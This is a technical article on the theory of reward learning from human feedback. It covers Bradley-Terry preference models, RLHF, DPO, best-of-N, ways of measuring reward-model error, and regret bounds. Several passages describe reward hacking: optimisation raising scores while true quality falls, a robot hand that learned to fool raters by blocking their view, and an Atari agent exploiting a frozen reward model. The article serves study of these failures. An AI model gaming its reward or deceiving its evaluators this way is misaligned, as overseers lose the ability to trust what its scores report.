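# How Accurate a Learned Reward Model Must Be: Assumptions in the Theory of Reward Learning from Feedback

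## How a reward is learned from feedback and then optimised

Reward learning from human feedback trains an AI system for tasks that nobody can score with a written rule, such as giving a helpful answer. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, and engineers fit a statistical model to those comparisons to predict which example people will prefer. The engineers then train the system to get high scores from that model. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of chat assistants adopted widely in the early 2020s.

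In the theory, the true reward $r^*(x,y)$ is a number for how good response $y$ to prompt $x$ is, and nobody observes it directly. The reward model $\hat r(x,y)$ is the estimate of it that engineers fit to the feedback. The two always differ somewhere. Theorists disagree about how much difference is tolerable, and on which responses, once an optimiser searches for responses with a high $\hat r$.

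### From comparisons to a reward model

The modern version of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair, which took them three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The team asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

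For language models, engineers usually take a model already fine-tuned on good demonstrations, sample two responses to the same prompt, and ask a person which is better. In this setting the language model is called a policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible response $y$ to a given prompt $x$.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

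$$P(\text{first response preferred to second}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the true rewards of the first and second response to the same prompt. Suppose these are 2 and 1. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 0.73, so people would be expected to choose the better response about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 raises that to about 95 in 100, and with no gap each response is equally likely to be chosen. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how likely each player is to win.

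Engineers then choose $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood, looking for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $\hat r$ differs by 1 between two responses, the loss on that pair is 0.31 when the person picks the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when they pick the other.

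The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards which differ only by such a prompt-dependent constant lead to the same optimal policy, so this ambiguity does not affect the optimisation. But a claim like "the reward model is within 0.1 of the truth" is meaningless until someone fixes the constant.

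Under Bradley-Terry the labels are also very noisy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges and drew 300,000 labels from its scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Of these labels, 33.6% contradicted the model's own scores.

Real people depart from the formula in other ways. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference in reward is very large. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula also cannot represent circular preferences. Raters may also be unable to see whether the task was done. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment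 in which people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it. A reward model could predict those raters' judgments perfectly and still be wrong about whether the hand had grasped the object. Song and colleagues, like Rafailov and colleagues, set this problem aside by taking $r^*$ to be whatever function produced the labels.

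### Three ways of optimising against it

The model before optimisation is called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and its responses are often the ones that people judged. In RLHF proper, engineers train a copy of it by reinforcement learning: the copy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the copy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

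$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is a density ratio, a response's probability under one policy divided by its probability under another. It equals 1 if training has not changed the response's probability and 50 if training has made the response fifty times more likely. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts against the score. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve some variety in the responses.

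The best policy for this objective satisfies $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$. It multiplies each response's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible to compute in practice, so the policy is trained with reinforcement learning instead.

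Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It draws $N$ responses from the reference policy, scores them with $\hat r$ and returns the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. The density ratio between the best-of-N policy and the reference policy never exceeds $N$, because the procedure can only return a response it has drawn, and $N$ draws are at most $N$ times as likely as one draw to include a given response. The usual formula for the KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 3.6 for $N=100$ and 5.9 for $N=1000$.

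KL doesn't work well as a common measure of how hard different methods have optimised. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning on summaries and found that human judges rated the two about equally at the same average reward, though reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model in KL.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. Their derivation turns the formula for the best policy around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly on the recorded comparisons:

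$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly on the pairs that the current policy orders wrongly, and it needs no fresh samples. The method still has a reward model, $\beta$ times the log density ratio, and this model can still be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve that earlier work fitted to ordinary RLHF also fits the win rates of DPO-type methods as the KL divergence grows. Song and colleagues show that a DPO policy can end up giving responses that the reference policy would never give, because training without fresh samples never measures the KL divergence on the policy's own output.

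### Learned reward models in 2026

Developers no longer use a learned reward for every task. Where a program can check the answer, as with unit tests or many mathematics problems, they mostly train on that check, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls the method of choice for reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained only on programmatic checks, partly to prevent noise from a reward model from overwhelming the training signal. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers still use learned rewards for qualities a program cannot test, such as helpfulness.

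*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an open NVIDIA model whose main stage of reinforcement learning uses checkable rewards. A separate RLHF stage follows to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. For the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model trained mainly by RLHF for chat quality, on a data blend that includes newly collected preferences. Its reward model is a language model that reasons before it judges, and it compares each response with a fixed response from another open model.

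*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still uses a classic Bradley-Terry scorer, taken off the shelf. It chooses reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward acts on the policy's own responses, and it warns that the scores are unbounded and noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better response. DPO can also precede reinforcement learning, as in *Thomson* (2026), which describes preference data built for this warm start. In production, teams rarely run the whole sequence only once, because they keep updating the preference data and the reward models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Much of the theory analyses the simpler case of one pass with a fixed $\hat r$.

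### Why a good test score is not enough

To say how well the optimisation went, theorists compare the policy obtained, $\hat\pi$, with some good policy $\pi^*$, called the comparator policy. Regret is the comparator's expected true reward minus that of the policy obtained:

$$\text{regret}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r^*(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$$

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure regret against any policy with high reward, not only the best possible one, and ask how small that regret can be for a given error in the reward model.

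In ordinary supervised learning, one measures a model's average error on held-out labelled examples and expects about the same error in use. This inference is sound when the examples in use come from the same distribution as the test examples. A reward model can satisfy this condition when it is tested, but the optimiser then shifts the distribution towards responses with high $\hat r$, which include both good responses and responses that the reward model overrates.

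A toy case makes the size of the effect visible. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. Response A has a true reward of 1, and the reward model gets it right. Response B has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 4. The reference policy produces B only 1% of the time, so the average error on its responses is a mere 0.04, and only 2 in 100 randomly drawn pairs contain one of each and could expose the fault. Take the policy that always answers A as the comparator. The formulas above then give:

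| Policy | Probability of B | Density ratio for B | Average score from reward model | Average true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.17 | 17 | 1.51 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Best-of-N, N = 100 | 0.63 | 63 | 2.90 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.80 | 80 | 3.41 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In this example, optimisation raises the score but lowers the true reward. This is called reward hacking, as is raising the score while the true reward stalls. No amount of optimisation helps here because the reference policy was already nearly perfect. Usually, the true reward can improve before it stalls or falls.

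The density ratio is a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives some probability to every response the new policy can produce, the average error under the new policy equals the average of the error times the density ratio under the reference policy. If the ratio never exceeds 80, the average error under the new policy is at most 80 times the average error under the reference policy. A bound on the ratio is called coverage. A KL penalty doesn't provide a good bound by itself, because it limits the average logarithm of the ratio and not its largest value. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand multiplies it by a million but adds only about 0.013 to the KL divergence. This increase is harmless unless the reward model is wildly wrong about that response.

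The same thing happens with real language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised against these. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N. Training the smaller models on more comparisons made the decline milder. In their set-up, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping, because it halted the policy sooner on the same curve and did not lead to a better one. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

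The amount of optimisation that is safe appears to grow only slowly with the amount of data. In a simplified model with independent Gaussian rewards, Aouad and colleagues derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. By that rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on $M$. These experiments and those of Gao and colleagues use a reward model as the ground truth, so they leave out errors by human judges.

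### An early statement of the assumption

Before most of this analysis existed, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed the two-stage method as a general approach to making AI systems do what their users intend. The paper states the assumptions behind the method, the first of which is "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy."

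Their argument for it is informal: most people manage to learn what others want, and machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as whether a picture shows a cat. They add that if acceptable behaviour is possible at all, some reward function has only acceptable optimal policies, such as one that rewards acceptable histories and nothing else. This is a fairly weak point, as they more or less acknowledge, because a suitable function could exist even if a model couldn't learn it from a practical amount of feedback.

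Leike and colleagues also recognised the problem of changing distributions. They wanted the reward model to be accurate even in situations the agent had never visited, and wrote that it was unclear what a principled solution would look like. They reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score rose while the actual game score collapsed. Their first suggestion was to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains, which Christiano and colleagues had already found to prevent this kind of exploitation.

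"Sufficiently" accurate is hard to define without describing the optimiser. In the toy case above, a policy trained with a penalty of β = 2 gives response B, the bad answer, about 4% of the time, and one might call the reward model accurate enough. At β = 0.5, the same reward model, with the same test error, produces a policy that gives response B 80% of the time.

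## Ways of stating that a reward model is accurate

In the toy case above, "test error" meant the average error on the reference policy's responses. Theorists also use several other measures, and a reward model can look nearly perfect by one and useless by another. In the following example, the reward model makes a single mistake on one prompt with three possible responses.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Reward model's score | Error |
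|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | just under 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | one in a million | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C is the worst response and has the highest score. It is also so rare that people judging a few thousand responses would almost certainly never see it.

The probabilities are those of the data distribution $\mu(y\mid x)$, which produced the responses that people judged. Song and colleagues define $\mu$ separately from the reference policy but set the two equal for their main results, as the example does. The error on a response is $e(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)$.

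### Largest error and average error

Uniform accuracy puts a bound on the largest error over all prompts and responses:

$$\max_{x,y}\,|\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)|$$

In the example this is 1. It would still be 1 if C were a trillion times rarer, because the formula does not include probability.

Average accuracy weights each error by how often the response occurs. The two usual versions are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

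$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\,|\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)|, \qquad \varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\right]$$

Both equal $10^{-6}$ here, since the only error has size 1 and probability $10^{-6}$. The root mean squared error, which is in units of reward, is $10^{-3}$. Huang and colleagues call squared error arguably the most common way to express the mismatch, but add that it may not be the tightest measure, in which case their bounds are conservative.

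Very different reward models can have a root mean squared error of $10^{-3}$. If a reward model is wrong by 0.001 on every response, an optimiser that uses it can lose at most 0.002 of true reward. The reward model in the example has the same root mean squared error, but all of its error is on one response.

The mean absolute error never exceeds the root mean squared error, which never exceeds the largest error, so a bound on the largest error also bounds the other two. In the other direction, the largest error is at most the mean absolute error divided by the probability of the rarest response. In the example this gives $10^{-6}/10^{-6}=1$, which equals the actual largest error. For real text the bound is useless because the probability it divides by is tiny. A response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), each with probability 1/2, has a probability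 of about $10^{-60}$, and most long responses are rarer than that.

The choice between a worst case and an average also arises in other parts of AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists worst-case robustness among its research priorities, and AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that arguments about average behaviour offer little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. Optimisation has a similar effect on a reward model even without an attacker, because the highest-scoring response in the example is the only one that the model scores incorrectly.

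### Error in reward differences

A measure suited to comparisons should leave out the constant that they cannot reveal. One can do this by drawing two responses to the same prompt and asking how far the model is from the true gap between them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\Big(\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)-\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

For a fixed prompt this is exactly twice the variance of the error $e(x,y)$. It is also twice the mean squared error that remains after one shifts the model's scores by the best possible constant. Song and colleagues write the condition in that form, with a constant $c(x)$ that may differ from prompt to prompt:

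$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)-c(x)\big)^2\right]\le\varepsilon$$

They describe this as the best one can hope for from training on Bradley-Terry comparisons, but for most of their analysis they assume the stronger version with $c(x)=0$. This is sensible for their negative results, which then show that DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is more accurate than comparisons could make it. Their positive results need only the weaker version, since the constants cancel in the proofs.

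In the example, the mean squared error in differences is about $2\times10^{-6}$, and its root is about $1.4\times10^{-3}$. The mean squared error in differences is at most twice the mean squared error of the scores, so if the second is small, the first is always small too. The converse is false, because adding 10 to all three scores raises their mean squared error to about 100 without changing the error in differences.

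The largest error also depends on the free constant. Subtracting 0.5 from all three scores leaves errors of −0.5 on A and B and +0.5 on C, which lowers the largest error from 1 to 0.5 but raises the mean absolute error from one in a million to 0.5. The two sets of scores are interchangeable for any purpose that involves only one prompt. The largest error in a *difference* between two scores is 1 in either case, so it is safer to report when the labels are comparisons.

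### Ranking error

Pairwise error leaves out the sizes of the gaps as well. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define it through the outcome of a contest between two responses. For a reward function $r$, let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $r(y)>r(y')$, 1/2 if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\,|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y')-\phi_{r^*}(y,y')|\,\right]$$

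A reversed order counts as a full mistake, and a tie under only one of the two reward functions counts as half a mistake. In the example, the model orders A and B correctly but ranks C above both when it should be below both. It therefore makes a mistake whenever exactly one of the two draws is C, which happens with probability about $2\times10^{-6}$.

Practitioners usually report the complement of this number, which they call accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs that the reward model and the true reward order the same way. It counts a pair tied under only one of the two as a full mistake, so its accuracy differs slightly from the complement when ties are common. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy became the primary metric for reward models in RLHF mainly because it requires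 only preference labels, not access to the true reward.

Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a second reward model scores A at 0.5, B at 0.5001 and C at 0.4999. Its ranking is perfect, but the variance of its scores under the reference policy is about $2.5\times10^{-9}$, compared with 0.04 for the true reward. Razin and colleagues prove that such low variance slows down policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning in RLHF, however good the ranking is. In their theory, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward than training with a much less accurate one. That comparison assumes an idealised policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters are consistent with this result.

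*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* objects that accuracy, like other measures in the literature, counts every deviation from the true reward as harmful. It argues that errors affect policy optimisation in different ways and that a single count of them is too coarse. This seems right, because the guarantees in the theory bound the worst that an error of a given size can do, and a particular error may do much less.

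### Why small ranking error and small squared error are different assumptions

Sriraman and Block prove that a model can rank responses almost perfectly without having small squared error, and that a model with tiny squared error can still rank responses poorly.

Their Lemma 2 shows that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have an arbitrarily large mean squared error. For any true reward $r^*$ that is not zero everywhere, let $\hat r=c\,r^*$ for a large constant $c$. Multiplying by a positive number preserves every ordering, so the pairwise error is 0. The mean squared error is $(c-1)^2$ times the average of $r^*(y)^2$, which grows without limit as $c$ grows. This requires unbounded rewards, which the lemma allows, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward model that scores A, B and C at 0.5, 0.5001 and 0.4999 has a pairwise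 error of 0 and a root mean squared error of 0.28.

Lemma 3 covers the opposite step. With probability $p$, the reference policy gives a response H, which has the maximum reward $R_{\max}$. Otherwise it gives one of a continuum of poor responses, whose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and $\varepsilon/2$. For each response, the reward model flips a fresh coin to decide whether to add $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to the true reward.

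- Every error has size $\varepsilon$, so the mean squared error is exactly $\varepsilon^2$.
- Two draws are both poor responses with probability $(1-p)^2$.
- Their coins differ half of the time. The noise then separates the scores by $2\varepsilon$, which swamps a true gap of at most $\varepsilon/2$.
- In those cases the order of the scores is random, and it is wrong half of the time.

The pairwise error is therefore at least $(1-p)^2/4$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. With $p=0.1$ it is at least 0.20, even if the mean squared error is one in a billion. Response H keeps the rewards on a reasonable scale. Without it, all the rewards would shrink towards 0 along with the error.

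The same can happen with a less artificial reward model that doesn't flip coins. If the true rewards in the running example are changed to 0.500 for A and 0.501 for B, and the model swaps the two scores, its root mean squared error is about 0.001. Its pairwise error is about 1/2, because half of all draws contain one A and one B, and the model orders every such pair incorrectly.

In this variant, if the model also scores C correctly, the *largest* error is 0.001 as well. Likewise, every error in Lemma 3 has size exactly $\varepsilon$. So even uniform accuracy, which implies accuracy on all the other numerical measures, does not imply accurate ranking. An error of at most $\delta$ everywhere guarantees the right order only for pairs whose true rewards differ by more than $2\delta$.

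The implication returns if near-ties are absent. Suppose any two different responses differ in true reward by at least $\Delta$. To misorder a pair, the model must then be wrong about the gap by at least $\Delta$, and Markov's inequality gives

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\le\frac{2\,\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}}{\Delta^2}$$

In the original example $\Delta$ is 0.4, so the bound is $1.25\times10^{-5}$, about six times the actual pairwise error. Free-form text has many near-ties, and the bound is of little use for them. Whether this matters depends on how success is measured. Choosing a response worth 0.500 over one worth 0.501 barely lowers expected reward, but it counts as a full loss under win rate.

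### The scale of the scores

Multiplying the reward model's scores in the example by 10 gives A, B and C scores of 5, 9 and 10. Best-of-N sampling still returns the same response from any set of candidates, because it uses only the order of the scores. The pairwise error is also unchanged, but the root mean squared error rises from 0.001 to about 6.6. Unlike squared error, pairwise error is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying $\hat r$ by a positive constant does not change it. Sriraman and Block give this difference as their first reason for considering squared error a poor match for best-of-N.

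They extend the point to any algorithm that uses $\hat r$ to select outputs, which is too broad. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, multiplying the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10. With $\beta=1$, the original scores raise the probability of B from 1/2 to about 0.60, and the multiplied scores raise it to about 0.98. Sampling among $N$ candidates with weights proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ also depends on scale. For such methods, a measure that disregards scale omits something that affects the result. In practice, developers often normalise the scores, as Razin and colleagues do before they compare reward models, which removes most of the arbitrariness in scale.

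Their second reason is that if people only compare responses, it is unclear whether a numerical true reward exists beyond the ordering. This is a fair concern, but its strength depends on how much one trusts the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, how often people choose each response carries information about the size of the gap in reward between the responses. If the model is wrong, the numbers it yields may mean very little, and it is safer to assume only an ordering.

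*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes one measure between these extremes, a distance called EPIC for comparing reward functions in tasks with many steps. EPIC first removes potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged, and then compares what remains by Pearson correlation. This correlation is unaffected by an added constant or a change of scale but, unlike a ranking, depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Because it is an average, it can still hide rare errors. In the example, the correlation between the model's scores and the true rewards is about 0.99999, despite the mistake about C.

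### Each prompt, or the average prompt

When there is more than one prompt, a theorist has to decide whether to bound the error on each prompt or only the average over them. Huang and colleagues define $\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)$ for a given prompt $x$, so their guarantee is about the response to that prompt. Song and colleagues average the error over both prompts and responses, and their guarantee is about average performance.

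Bounding the average error over prompts is a weaker assumption. If a reward model is perfect on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and has a mean squared error of 1 on the last, its average mean squared error is 0.001. That may be acceptable for a chat assistant as a whole but not for the person who types the last prompt. A bound on the average still limits how many prompts can have large errors. If the average is $10^{-4}$, at most 1% of prompts can have a mean squared error of $10^{-2}$ or more, but the bound can't be used to determine which prompts those are.

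Sriraman and Block fix a single prompt for simplicity and note that one can average over prompts at the end. This works for a claim about average performance, but an average does not give a guarantee for each prompt. Even a bound for each prompt is much weaker than uniform accuracy, because it still averages over responses. The example has only one prompt, and averaging over responses still hides C.

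Averages over prompts also depend on the prompts used. Razin and colleagues point out that a benchmark figure may be misleading if the benchmark's prompts differ much from those used in RLHF training.

### What held-out labels can estimate

Testing on held-out comparisons cannot reliably measure the largest error, because a random test set of 10,000 pairs has only about a 2% chance of containing C. Average errors are easier to estimate, because missing C changes the estimate little as long as the error on C is bounded. If the model scored C at 1,001 instead of 1, the mean squared error would be about 1, but the measured error would still be 0 on most test sets. The pairwise error would remain $2\times10^{-6}$, since no pair can count as more than one mistake. Theorems about squared error usually assume that rewards lie in a known range, which limits this problem.

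Label noise is a further difficulty, even for pairwise error. The true rewards of A and B differ by just 0.4, so under Bradley-Terry a reward model that always ranks B above A will agree with only about 60% of the labels on that pair, even though its accuracy against the true reward is perfect. Taking the majority of many labels for each pair helps, but with odds this close it takes about 100 labels to get the right answer 98% of the time.

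Repeated labelling does not correct mistakes that most raters share. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes label error, which comes from the limits of human judgement, from the reward model's generalisation error. Held-out labels from the same kind of rater can reveal generalisation error, but not a shared mistake like the one about the robot hand.

The table takes the labels to be comparisons and sets shared mistakes aside.

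| Measure | Value in the example | What it leaves out | Can held-out labels estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 1 | How rare the response is | No, because random samples miss rare responses |
| Mean absolute error | $10^{-6}$ | Bounded errors on very rare responses | Only after fixing the constant, and only if Bradley-Terry holds and rewards are bounded |
| Root mean squared error | $10^{-3}$ | The same, though large errors weigh more | On the same conditions |
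| Root mean squared error in differences | $1.4\times10^{-3}$ | Rare errors, and any constant added for a whole prompt | Yes, from how often people choose each response, if Bradley-Terry holds and rewards are bounded |
| Pairwise error | $2\times10^{-6}$ | Rare errors, the sizes of gaps, and scale | Yes, after allowing for noise in the labels |
| Any of the averages, taken over prompts as well | Unchanged, with one prompt | Errors concentrated on a few prompts | More easily than a bound for each prompt, which needs many labels per prompt |

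## Guarantees that hold for any learner and any optimiser

A theoretical guarantee turns a bound on the reward model's error into a bound on regret. The most general kind uses the error bound and nothing else. It holds whether engineers fitted the reward model with a neural network or a lookup table, and whether they optimised against it by reinforcement learning or by scoring every possible response. Theorists call this algorithm-agnostic analysis, and its claims have the following form:

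> For every true reward $r^*$, every reward model $\hat r$ whose error is at most $\varepsilon$, and every policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for $\hat r$, the regret is at most $g(\varepsilon)$.

The aim is to find a function $g$ that shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The words "every policy" matter when two responses tie for the highest score, because the optimiser may then return the worse one.

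Huang and colleagues take $\hat r$ and its error as given, without analysing how it was trained. They are less strict about the optimiser than about the learner, because they look for the algorithm that performs best with such a reward model instead of assuming one that simply maximises $\hat r$.

A guarantee for any learner covers every reward model within the error bound, so a single bad one refutes it, even if no training run would ever produce that model. Once proved, the guarantee also holds for training methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer who switches to a new architecture has to measure the error again, but the same proof still applies.

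### Three sources of regret

Adding and subtracting the expected scores of both policies splits the regret on one prompt into three terms:

$$\text{regret}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]}_{\text{underrating of the comparator}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]}_{\text{optimisation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]}_{\text{overrating of the chosen policy}}$$

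This is an identity, so it holds for any two policies and any reward model. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the comparator always answers B, which is worth 0.9 and scores 0.9. The policy that maximises the score always answers C, which is worth 0 and scores 1. The three terms are then 0, −0.1 and 1, so the regret is 0.9.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version for learning multi-step tasks from a fixed dataset. They call the three terms intrinsic uncertainty, optimisation error and spurious correlation. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same names for the terms of a similar bound. An older result, from Talvitie (2018) in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, has much the same form. It bounds a planner's loss by the average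 error in its value estimates, with half the weight on situations the chosen policy reaches and the rest on situations the comparator reaches or leads into.

The optimisation gap is at most zero for a policy that maximises the score exactly, because no other policy has a higher expected score. If training stops $\eta$ short of the highest possible score, the gap is at most $\eta$. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy does at least as well on the penalised objective as the comparator does, so its gap is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For the comparator that always answers B, this divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69, so with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty adds at most 0.07 to the regret.

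In practice the gap can be the largest of the three terms. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that policy-gradient training on a perfectly correct reward can stall around a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. In the accompanying demonstration, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. With these correct rewards, the policy first moved to the mediocre response and stagnated there. When the mediocre response's score was lowered to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one, so an error of 1.8 in the reward model improved the outcome. The error helps to close the gap and adds nothing to the first or third term, because neither a comparator that always gives the best response nor a policy that has converged on it involves the mediocre one.

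The same paper reports a practical case of training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the outset, giving half the reward for each constraint could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas rewarding only fully correct responses could teach both. In some exceptions, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing credit failed.

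### Uniform accuracy limits regret to 2ε

Suppose the reward model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, and the policy maximises the score exactly. The first term is then at most $\varepsilon$, the second is at most 0 and the third is at most $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$\text{regret}\le 2\varepsilon$$

This bound involves no probability. It holds however far the policy moves from the data distribution, and against any comparator, including the best possible policy. If the error bound holds on every prompt separately, so does this one. An inexact optimiser adds its optimisation gap to the bound.

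The factor of 2 can't be improved. Suppose one response has a true reward of $2\varepsilon$, another has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores both at $\varepsilon$. Both errors are $\varepsilon$ and the scores tie, so an optimiser can return the response with reward 0, which gives a regret of $2\varepsilon$.

The bound also holds when comparisons leave a constant undetermined in the scores for each prompt. The first and third terms sum to the chosen policy's average error minus the comparator's average error, where error means $\hat r-r^*$, so any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels. Regret is therefore at most the largest error in a *difference* between two scores. In the example, that error is 1, only slightly more than the actual regret of 0.9.

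### Errors that do no harm

The proof of the $2\varepsilon$ bound uses much less than uniform accuracy. The sum can increase only if the reward model scores the comparator's responses too low or the optimiser's final responses too high. Overrating the comparator's responses or underrating any others doesn't weaken the bound.

For instance, let the reward model in the example score B and C correctly and give A a score of −100. The largest error is now 100.5, so the $2\varepsilon$ bound allows a regret of 201, but the optimiser picks B and the regret is 0. Uniform accuracy is therefore sufficient for low regret but not necessary. It would be enough for the reward model to satisfy two weaker conditions:

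- On average, it scores the comparator's responses at most $\varepsilon_1$ too low.
- It scores no response more than $\varepsilon_2$ too high.

Regret is then at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$.

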